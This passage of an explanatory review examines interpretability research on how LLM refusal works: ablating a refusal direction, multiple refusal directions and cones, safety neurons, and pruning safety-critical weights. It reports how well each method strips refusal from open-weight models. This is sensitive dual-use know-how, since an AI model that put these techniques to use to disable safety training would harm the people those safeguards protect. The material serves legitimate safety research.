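Ablation was much less effective when Llama-2 had its default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation that tells the model to avoid harmful content. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B without the refusal direction gave harmful answers to 80% when it had no system prompt, but to only 23% with the default one. For Llama-2 70B, the rates were 63% and 4%. A system prompt made little difference to Qwen models, even when it was Llama-2's. With its system prompt, Llama-2 can therefore avoid most harmful answers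 without the direction, perhaps by following the safety instruction as it would any other. Many yeast genes likewise appear dispensable or important depending on the conditions.

### Scores on tests of ability

Arditi and colleagues ran six standard tests on every model, with and without the direction. The table shows their results averaged over the 13 models, with changes in percentage points.

| Test | What it measures | Average change | Largest drop | Models that scored lower |
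|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 | 9 |
| ARC | School science questions | −0.3 | −1.1 | 9 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 | 8 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday description continues | 0.0 | −2.5 | 7 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 | 13 |

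On the first five tests, Arditi and colleagues could not distinguish most of the changes from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. In total, though, 43 scores fell, 20 rose and two stayed the same. These results aren't independent, since each model contributes five of them, but a very small general drop in performance seems likely. Whether a drop of half a point counts as a side effect depends on the threshold, as it does in the yeast screens.

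The drop on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss because it occurred in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where models with and without safety training might reasonably differ. One of their examples is a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejects the premise, while the ablated model suggests reasons for a cover-up. The original model did not refuse the question, so ablation may also have made the model less likely to contradict the user. Most of these tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and later studies looked for side effects elsewhere.

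### Screening the candidates

Removing the direction had few side effects partly because of how Arditi and colleagues chose it. They could compute a different *r* for each layer at each of several token positions, which gives 160 candidates in a model with 32 layers and five positions. They discarded candidates that failed to cause refusal when added or that noticeably changed the model's outputs on harmless instructions when removed. From the rest, they generally took the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

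The discarded candidates were also differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and there may have been many of them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used the same method on newer models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. In many of these models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates had side effects that were too large.

The screening is reasonable for finding out whether any direction controls refusal with little effect on other behaviour, and Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof". But it is a misleading measure of how closely refusal is tied to other behaviour. The stickleback mutation in *pitx-1* spares the gene's vital functions, but a biologist who searched for such a mutation and found it could not conclude that the gene has no vital functions.

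The screen also compared only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, on 32 harmless instructions. A direction could pass and still change what the model wrote later in the answer, as the TruthfulQA results suggest.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, because removing it mostly stops models from refusing and adding it makes them refuse whatever the request. Llama-2's behaviour with its system prompt shows that the direction is necessary only under some conditions. Even where both claims hold, they leave three questions open.

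A model could need several directions in order to refuse, just as vision in dim light needs several proteins. Removing one would not reveal the others, so the experiment leaves open whether the refusal direction is unique.

Adding a large vector at every token could make the model refuse through a mechanism it rarely uses for ordinary requests, so the result may not show how the model normally refuses.

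It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". They also looked at four base models, which have not had chat training and do not refuse harmful requests by default. In these models, harmful and harmless instructions already differed along the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. Chat training seems to have linked refusal to a distinction already present in the model. Removing the direction might then stop refusal by removing some of the model's information about the request, which would be mediated pleiotropy. Later researchers tested this by looking for a separate harmfulness direction.

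### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from harmful requests only, but models also decline requests for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected 11 kinds of non-compliance and computed a direction for each. Some involve safety, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others involve requests that are incomplete, have no determinable answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with a body and a past.

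They compared the directions by their cosines. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close (0.92), while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling error can't explain such differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.97 or more. Subject matter probably doesn't explain them either, since every kind covered many subjects.

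Despite these differences, adding the directions had similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested each one on 200 requests, half of which the model should refuse. At the strengths they mainly report, nearly every direction made all three of their models refuse almost every request. The clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, with which Qwen 7B refused about half of the requests and Llama 3 8B about two thirds.

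Results at lower strengths are more informative, because directions can't be told apart once they make a model refuse everything. At one intermediate strength, the hate speech direction made Gemma refuse every harmless request, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. Joad and colleagues note that directions for safety-related kinds generally take effect at lower strengths. The trade-off still looks similar when two directions cause equal over-refusal. The crime direction at a low strength made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless requests and 98% of harmful ones, and the direction for humanizing requests at a higher strength made it refuse 66% and 100%. The rates for harmful requests are too close to the maximum to rule out a difference, but they are consistent with one shared control.

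The directions did change how the models refused. With the direction for humanizing requests, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI, even when the request was harmful. With the crime direction, 88% of its refusals cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the humanizing direction mostly produced refusals that cited safety.

### Ablating one kind at a time

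Joad and colleagues also ablated a direction computed from safety-related requests and measured how often each model still refused. They used 47 requests of each kind, all of which Gemma had originally refused.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Help with crimes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
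| Unqualified professional advice | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| General safety, first dataset | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| General safety, second dataset | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Over-refusal test set | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Treating the model as human | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No determinable answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

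In Gemma, ablation ended almost all safety refusals but left 34% to 45% of non-safety refusals. Some other component must support the refusals that remained. The direction came from safety-related requests, but ablating it also removed more than half of the non-safety refusals, so the two kinds are not fully separate. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues did not check that these models had originally refused the same requests, and because Llama's refusals do not divide clearly into safety and non-safety kinds.

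The results are also harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier that sometimes counts a clarifying question as a refusal. For example, it recorded a refusal when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked. Asking for more detail is the right response to an incomplete request, so some of the remaining "refusals" may be a different trait that the classifier labels as refusal.

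When Joad and colleagues ablated directions that were each computed from one kind of request, most of the ablations ended few refusals. In Gemma, ablating the most effective of the 11 directions ended 14% of refusals across all kinds of request, and ablating any of the others ended 4% or less. But adding any one of these directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything, so a direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary.

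The effect of removing a refusal direction depends heavily on the prompts used to derive it, so a failed ablation does not show that refusal lies elsewhere. Removing a direction derived from a general safety dataset eliminated 2% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one derived from a differently filtered sample of the same dataset eliminated 76%.

Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from all 11 kinds ended 70% to 87% of refusals, which they take as evidence of a common component. However, their appendix lists those figures under other ways of selecting prompts. Directions drawn evenly from all 11 kinds ended 27% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. This still suggests some overlap between the kinds, but much less than the 70% to 87% range does.

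### Shared and specialized features

To see what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to describe another model's activations as sums of a few standard directions, called features:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's fixed direction, and each *z* is the amount of that feature in a particular activation. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping most of the *z*s at zero. Since each feature is active on relatively few texts, a person can often guess what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

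For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. They concluded that the 11 kinds share a core of features and that each also has some specialized ones. This could explain their other results. For example, if each refusal direction is the sum of one shared feature and one specialized feature, all equally strong and at right angles to each other, then any two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues observed. Adding either direction adds the shared feature, so both cause refusal. But ablating the direction for one kind removes only half of the shared feature from the model's activations on a request of another kind, which may not be enough to stop the model from refusing.

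The evidence for the shared core is mixed. In each of three layers of Gemma, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-ranked of 16,384 features for each kind. Between 878 and 893 features per layer appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap may be inflated, because sparse autoencoders often activate only around a hundred features per token. Lists of 1,000 therefore probably include many features that are almost never active on either group of requests, and these could fill the ends of all 11 lists even if they were unrelated to refusal.

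Joad and colleagues ran a more convincing test with far fewer features. For each kind, they averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features and added the result to the model's activations. At the highest strength they tried, Gemma refused between 71% and 100% of harmful requests, depending on the kind, and over-refusal also rose. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

Joad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the highest-ranked features using the texts that activated them most. Some features seemed to concern harmful content in general, while others were specific to harassment, exact predictions or requests to transcribe audio. GPT-4 labelled one feature as harmful public communications when shown examples of every kind, but as requests for unsupported media when shown only requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may have several roles, or the labels may mostly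 reflect which examples GPT-4 received.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions in a different way. They started with a random direction and repeatedly adjusted it until adding it caused refusal and ablating it ended refusal without changing answers to harmless requests.

Across seven models, ablating the usual difference between averages lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points on average, while ablating the direction optimized by Wollschläger and colleagues lowered them by 3.1. Nearly half of the apparent side effect therefore came from the choice of direction, which makes that part spurious pleiotropy. The remaining 3.1 points could reflect a real link between refusal and truthfulness, or a direction that is still imperfect. Wollschläger and colleagues also selected against changes on harmless requests, so their result again shows how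 small the side effects of removal can be, rather than how large they typically are.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole sets of refusal directions. They started from several directions at right angles, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and considered every sum of the form

*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

where no *λ* is negative and at least one is positive. These sums form a cone. With two starting directions, for example, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized the starting directions so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested. Their project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, adds that larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones of higher dimension than smaller ones.

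These cones show that the refusal direction isn't unique, which is consistent with the finding that removing one direction can end refusal. If removing any one of them is enough, refusal must need several of them at once, because if they were backups for each other, the remaining directions would still produce refusals.

Directions at right angles could still be parts of the same process, because later layers can combine them. Ablating one may therefore change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the other unaffected throughout the model. They found several refusal directions that also passed this test, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than right angles alone.

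### The same direction in 14 languages

Refusal directions vary much less between languages than between kinds of request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. They ablated a direction computed from English requests and tested the models on 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose sharply in all the languages where the models had reliably refused. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had much the same effect in three models, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel.

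Yoruba was an exception because the models had barely learned to refuse in it. Even without ablation, the three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma's compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, and to zero in most other languages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models share a refusal direction across languages but separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They describe the direction as downstream of recognizing harm, so a model may fail to refuse because too little of the harm signal reaches it. The study is limited because they discarded candidate directions that disturbed harmless outputs and translated their requests from the same English originals. The study therefore shows that refusal of one type of content generalizes across languages, but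 leaves open whether different types of refusal share a mechanism.

### Does one control axis mean one mechanism?

A direction that turns all refusals on or off could be a point that several mechanisms pass through, just as a building's main switch controls lights on separate circuits. The refusals that survive ablation and the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found both suggest more than one mechanism. Adding very different directions has similar effects, which suggests that the mechanisms share a step. Most plausibly, several processes can lead a model to decline a request, and many of them depend on a common signal.

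The existence of separate refusal mechanisms is still an inference. The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports two perpendicular refusal directions related to two categories of harm, but acknowledges that it cannot yet prove that such components have different causes. The angle between two directions describes only the model's activations, so to show that two mechanisms are separate, researchers would have to remove each one and find that each removal stops a different set of refusals.

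Some researchers would reply that the distinction matters little in practice. Arditi and colleagues argue that because removing refusal is so simple, current safety training is fragile in any model whose weights are public. Someone who wants to remove the refusals needs only one direction that works, however many others exist. This argument is strong for refusals on safety grounds in the models tested, and the results across languages strengthen it. It is weaker for other models. Llama-2 with its system prompt was already a partial exception, all models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary ones.

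The reply also matters less to developers, who usually want to adjust refusal without removing it. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their directions increased over-refusal along with refusal, which would make a single axis a poor tool for this. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that, at any given level of over-refusal, models refused more harmful requests with their optimized directions than with the usual difference between averages. The choice of direction therefore matters to developers, even if someone who only wants to end refusal could use any of several.

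## Removing neurons, weights and weight subspaces linked to safety

The refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations, and many attention heads and neurons can contribute to it. Other researchers have looked for the specific neurons and weights behind safety behaviour. Some removed or replaced neurons and weights and tested what the model could still do. Others compared how different kinds of training change the weights. They disagree about whether any parts of the model are specific to safety, though less than their conclusions suggest.

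### Subtracting the weights that serve other abilities

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models for safety and utility. The safety score estimates how much setting the weight to zero would disturb the model's refusals of harmful requests, and the utility score estimates the same for its answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers also scored larger units called ranks. The weights in a layer form matrices, or grids of numbers, and each matrix in the 7-billion-parameter model is a sum of up to 4,096 of these simple components.

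When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the smaller model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the top safety rank from each matrix reduced accuracy to 0.38. Three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375, and the model had lost nearly all the ability that the tests measure. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a safety failure, even if it was gibberish. The result is therefore poor evidence that the removed weights were specific to safety, just as the death of a yeast cell after a gene knockout is poor evidence of what the gene specifically does.

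They then took the weights that scored highest for safety, excluded those that also scored highest for utility, and removed the rest from the model. For ranks, they removed only the part of the safety components that was at right angles to the main utility components. The table shows the best results they report for the smaller model, with harmful requests asked in the ordinary way.

| Removed from the model | Harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase | Average accuracy |
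|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.58 |
| Top safety weights | Nearly all | About 0.35 |
| Top safety weights minus utility weights, under 1% of the model | 6–21% | 0.54–0.58 |
| Top safety weights minus utility weights, 2–3% of the model | 70–92% | 0.51–0.53 |
| Top safety ranks minus utility ranks | 65–71% | 0.57–0.59 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the regions critical for safety are sparse and that removing them mostly spares general ability. But subtracting the top utility weights guarantees part of this result. A geneticist who listed every gene that affects vision in dim light, then crossed out those that also affect the heart, the liver or the skeleton, would find that the remaining genes affect mainly vision, however many had been crossed out. The sizes of the sets of weights that remained imply that about half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights, roughly ten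 times the overlap expected by chance.

If refusal had depended only on shared weights, removing the weights left after the subtraction would have changed little. Wei and colleagues therefore found that at least some of what refusal needs is separable from what the six tests need. As with the refusal direction, though, this is only an existence proof.

The side effects are also larger than they look in the table. Guessing scores about 0.375, so a fall from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.53 removes a quarter to a third of the model's advantage over chance. Wei and colleagues also tried many combinations of cutoffs and reported the most successful ones, which tends to make the result look better. The evidence from removing ranks is stronger because accuracy hardly changed, although the model still refused around a third of harmful requests.

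The same experiments show that finding where a model represents harm isn't enough to find what makes it refuse. Wei and colleagues tried to tell harmful from harmless instructions using the activity of one attention head at a time, and succeeded with over 95% accuracy for more than half of the 1,024 heads. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the most accurate heads ended fewer refusals than removing the subtracted weights. Information about harm is available in much of the model, and refusal seems to use only some of it.

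### How stable is a safety region?

If a model had a distinct safety region, different sets of harmful requests should lead researchers to roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with four methods of finding safety regions, ten datasets and four model families. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights two regions share by the number in either. The overlap was low to moderate, and it dropped significantly when they refined the regions using harmless requests.

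The second result suggests that much of what different safety regions share is general machinery, and that the supposedly pure remainder left by the subtraction depends more on which requests the researchers used. The remainder could still be related to refusal, because several different sets of weights could each be enough to disrupt refusal, just as Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions that each control it. But a developer who wanted to protect a model's safety region would not know which set of weights to protect.

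In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an on–off switch for every attention head and neuron to look for a small set that produces safe behaviour, separate from the large remainder that supports the model's other abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier, rated the answers by their content, so gibberish should not have inflated this figure as it could have inflated Wei and colleagues' results.

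Yu and colleagues describe the safety parts as structurally distinct from those for general ability. However, their search penalizes overlap between the two sets, so it favours distinct sets. Removing the safety set also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, from 69.7 to 64.2, which is how they calculate that 92.1% of general ability was preserved. When Arditi and colleagues removed a direction from other models, the largest drop they saw on MMLU was two points.

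Yu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only a safety set of about 1% of the model's heads and neurons. They report that the reduced model gave no harmful answers, and take this as evidence that the set is sufficient for safety. A model that produced only gibberish would also give no harmful answers, so the test would need to count coherent refusals as well.

### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

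In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to restore safety by replacing the activity of some neurons rather than removing parts of the model. They trained Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters to hold conversations, and then trained them further to avoid harmful answers. This safety training only rescaled the neurons' activity and left the patterns they write unchanged, so the researchers could compare each neuron before and after it. They ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between the two versions of a model while it wrote an answer.

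The researchers then ran the versions with and without safety training side by side. At every token, they copied the activity of the top-ranked neurons from the safety-trained version into the other one. Copying about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, made the version without safety training almost as safe as the trained one. Copying the same number of random neurons had no such effect. In genetic terms, the experiment is closer to a rescue than to a knockout. It shows that these neurons can produce most of the effect of safety training, but not that the model would lose its safety without them.

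Chen and colleagues report over 90% recovery in the conversational models. They appear to have compared final scores, which include safety that the model already had. If we count only the improvement from safety training, their results on four sets of harmful prompts imply that copying restored between 67% and 104% of it, with an average of about 84%. In some cases, therefore, a substantial part of the effect lies outside the 20,000 neurons.

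The neurons don't look specialized. Chen and colleagues checked which words the top neurons in Llama-2 make more likely, and found none related to safety. One neuron promoted words about food, another promoted conjunctions, and a third promoted closing brackets. These word lists are a crude guide to what a neuron does, but they suggest that safety training uses neurons that also have other functions.

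Chen and colleagues then repeated the search after training for other goals, such as helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text. The safety ranking was strongly correlated with the helpfulness ranking and much less with the others. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. Two random sets of 20,000 neurons would share about 600 to 1,100, depending on the model.

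Chen and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons affect both safety and helpfulness by copying the neurons' activity between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. Trained scoring models rated the answers for harm and helpfulness. Copying activity from the helpful version of Llama-2 into the safe version raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. The reverse lowered helpfulness by 3.5 and harm by 12.9. Safety training itself had lowered the harm score by 9.4 on the same prompts. Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions.

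Chen and colleagues use this to explain the alignment tax, the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training. On their account, safety and helpfulness require different activity from the same neurons, so a model can't fully achieve both. This is pleiotropy at the level of the neuron, with opposing effects like those of the *TCF2* variant on prostate cancer and diabetes.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the trade-off is that Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness on the same prompts as safety, which were designed to draw out harmful answers. A model that declines such a prompt will usually seem less helpful than one that answers it, so the swap may have changed only whether the model answers, which then affected both scores. That would be mediated pleiotropy, and it would not explain why safety training makes a model worse at harmless tasks. Measuring helpfulness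 on harmless requests would help to show whether the swap also affects helpfulness in other ways. Because 15,000 neurons were swapped at once, the experiment also can't show whether each neuron affects both traits or whether some affect safety and others affect helpfulness.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) describe a smaller case in which the link between two behaviours is easier to understand. They asked Qwen3.5-2B factual questions and suggested a wrong answer after it had answered correctly. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions, but on none after they removed 20 neurons. Removing ten neurons also stopped it from correcting false claims in users' questions, which it had previously done about half the time on a set of 200. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever has just been stated, which is useful when the user has made a mistake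 but harmful when the model was right. As with the yeast gene *HIS7*, one function could account for both effects, and deleting the neurons to remove the bad effect also removes the good one.

### Comparing the changes that training makes

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, asked whether safety training changes a part of the weights that other training does not. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind of training, they calculated the update by subtracting the weights before training from the weights afterwards. Each matrix in this update can be split into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the weights changed along them. The highest-ranked directions span the update's dominant subspace.

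They compared several updates. One turned the base model into a chat model, and another came from training on safe answers to risky questions. A "useful" update came from training on mathematical word problems, and a "harmful" one from training on harmful answers. If *v*₁, *v*₂, … are the dominant directions of one update and *w*₁, *w*₂, … those of another, all with length 1, the overlap is

overlap = (1/*k*) × the sum of (*vᵢ · wⱼ*)² over all pairs

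where *k* is the number of directions in the smaller set. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. The safety and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, though one would expect them to be if safety had its own subspace, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the models that had been through ordinary chat training, while the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the models trained only for safety.

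Ponkshe and colleagues also tested these subspaces by keeping only the part of a useful or harmful update that lay within the dominant subspace of the safety or chat training. Compared with an equally large part chosen at random, this part of a useful update improved mathematics more, and this part of a harmful update made the model more harmful. The differences were often small. At one setting in Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the harmfulness score was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. When they trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and then removed the part of the update within the safety subspace, mathematical ability and harmfulness declined together.

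Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are not specific to safety. Almost any change along them has a large effect on behaviour, so a filter based on them would suppress useful learning along with harmful learning.

### Do these findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare results for the same kind of component. Wei and colleagues also found that the components most important for safety were important for everything else, since removing the top rank reduced the model to chance performance. They got a selective effect only after excluding what was shared. Ponkshe and colleagues looked mainly at the largest directions of each update, where the shared part should be most prominent.

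A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that safety training moves the weights 10 units along a direction *g*, which all training uses, and 1 unit along a direction *s*, which only safety uses. Mathematical training moves them 10 units along *g* and 1 unit along another direction, *m*. If the three directions are at right angles, the cosine between the two updates is

(10 × 10) ÷ (√101 × √101) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

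The updates look almost identical, and *s* makes up only about 1% of the squared size of the safety update. Yet *s* might be what makes the model refuse, and removing it would leave the model's mathematical ability intact. Ponkshe and colleagues varied how many directions they included, but a few directions specific to safety among hundreds of shared ones would still barely affect the overlap.

Their test of activations is also compatible with a refusal direction. They found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematical problems. If two subspaces have 100 directions each and share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses.

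The studies also differ in what they measure. Weight updates show what training changed, while ablations test what the finished model uses, and these may be in different places. Liu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and found that all the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention heads. None of those weights belonged to the 50 neurons they had linked to refusal, so comparing updates alone would have missed these neurons. The researchers suggest that chat training sends new signals through neurons that already existed.

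Harmful training may not simply reverse safety training. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, then trained the model further on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken refusal. The model lost its refusals almost as often with nearly half of its weights frozen as with none, except after very little training. They suspect further training creates routes around the original mechanism. If so, a harmful update could have little in common with a safety update, even in a model with a well-defined safety mechanism.

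Researchers still disagree about how far the results generalize. Ponkshe and colleagues go too far in inferring that selective removal is impossible. Wei and colleagues ended most refusals, with almost no loss of accuracy, by removing ranks that themselves formed a linear subspace. But the studies had different aims. Wei and colleagues were breaking an existing behaviour, Ponkshe and colleagues were trying to keep a new one out, and Orgad and colleagues were pruning the weights behind harmful responses. Removing one essential part is enough to break a behaviour, while protecting it requires covering every route by which training could get around it. The pessimism of Ponkshe and colleagues therefore seems better founded for defences than for ablation.

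### Losing the wording of a refusal

All of these results depend on what counts as losing safety. Liu and colleagues provide the clearest example. In Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 neurons, they looked for neurons that influence whether an answer opens with a word typical of refusal, such as "Sorry", or of agreement, such as "Sure". Removing the top 50 reduced the model's preference for the refusal words by 57% on 200 new harmful prompts. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

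They then read the model's answers to 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases, the refusal became a warning. When asked about making a bomb, for example, the original model said it could not help. The altered model said this is illegal and dangerous and described the legal consequences, but gave no instructions. Another 96 answers were unclear. Some began a story or an article on the requested theme, including one titled "The Climate Change Myth". Only three answers counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. The one Liu and colleagues print calls the requested software illegal and unethical, so even this count may be too high.

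The same ablation appeared much more effective in another of their tests. They generated short answers to 14 prompts that the original model had refused and recorded whether the ablated model complied, which it did on 12. These prompts came from the set they had used to find the neurons, so the ablation probably worked unusually well on them. But the gap between the two tests is probably too large for that alone to explain, and much of it must come from the scoring.

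| What counts as a loss of safety in Qwen3-4B | Result after removing 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| Compliance in short answers to the original prompts | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Any shift to a warning, an unclear answer or compliance | 395 of 520 (76%) |
| An unclear answer or compliance | 99 of 520 (19%) |
| Compliance | 3 of 520 (0.6%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control superficial refusal phrases, while the model's more robust tendency to warn about harm was acquired before safety training. Removing 500 neurons did not eliminate the warnings. Their conclusion fits the data, but so do other explanations. The ablation weakened the preference for refusal words without eliminating it, so it may resemble a partial loss of a gene's function more than a knockout. Backup neurons might also have taken over the function of those removed.

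The 50 neurons don't control every kind of refusal in the same way. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, only two thirds of the neurons were the same, and the new set didn't include the most important neuron from the general set. Removing the general set made the model's refusals firmer on 7 of 17 suicide prompts.

Results also vary between models. In this comparison, removing 50 neurons weakened the preference for refusal words by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and not at all in Gemma 2 9B. Joad and colleagues ended almost all safety refusals in Gemma 2 9B by removing a direction, so refusal can be localized as a direction and still be hard to find among neurons. The search method may partly explain why removing neurons had no effect in that model, since Liu and colleagues note that their standard calculation is less reliable for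 Gemma's architecture. By contrast, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports individual neurons that each gate refusal of harmful requests in seven models.

For Qwen3-4B, the chart of components and behaviours therefore needs separate columns for at least two behaviours that many studies combine, the wording of refusals and the withholding of dangerous information. The wording depends heavily on 50 neurons, but the model mostly still withholds dangerous information without them. If answers are scored only by phrases like "I can't help", a model that still withholds bomb-making instructions could be counted as having lost its safety behaviour. Wei and colleagues scored answers this way, so some of those counted in their 92% may also have been warnings.

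## Whether refusing, recognizing harm and producing harm can be lost separately

Removing 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B weakened its refusal wording more than its caution, but a selective loss like this does not by itself show that two behaviours depend on different parts of a model.

### Single and double dissociations

A single dissociation is a removal that impairs one behaviour and spares another. It is weak evidence that the two behaviours depend on separate parts of the model, because the spared one may just be easier. Suppose a model uses the same ability to judge whether a request is harmful and to explain why, but explaining requires more of it. Mild damage to that ability would then ruin the explanations and leave the judgements correct. The first two rows of this table show that pattern with invented scores out of 100.

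| | Explaining why a request is harmful | Judging whether it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 95 |
| Part A removed | 40 | 93 |
| Part B removed | 88 | 55 |

The third row makes this a double dissociation, which a single ability can no longer explain. If both scores depended on how much of one ability was left, the explanation scores would mean that removing A left less of it than removing B (40 against 88), while the judgement scores would mean that removing A left more (93 against 55). These can't both be true, so the behaviours must depend on at least two things.

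The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, where a double dissociation is evidence that two functions can be lost separately. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. The genetic counterpart is a separation-of-function mutation, which destroys one function of a gene and spares another. The mutation in *pitx-1* that shrinks the stickleback's pelvis is close to this. Two such mutations in one gene, each destroying a different function, would be a double dissociation within that gene.

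The standard objection is that "at least two things" need not mean two modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations appear in distributed networks with no separable components. Selecting extreme cases can also produce double dissociations. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the same nerve pathway, whose scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73. Yet one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated all the words.

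Researchers who ablate models don't have to compare different patients, but they do search for extreme cases. If every weight in a network contributed to two behaviours by random amounts, researchers could mainly damage either behaviour by removing the weights that matter most for it and least for the other, even though no weight is dedicated to either. A search over billions of weights will probably find some selective removal, so it matters more how few weights have to be removed and whether the same search fails for other pairs of behaviours.

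### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

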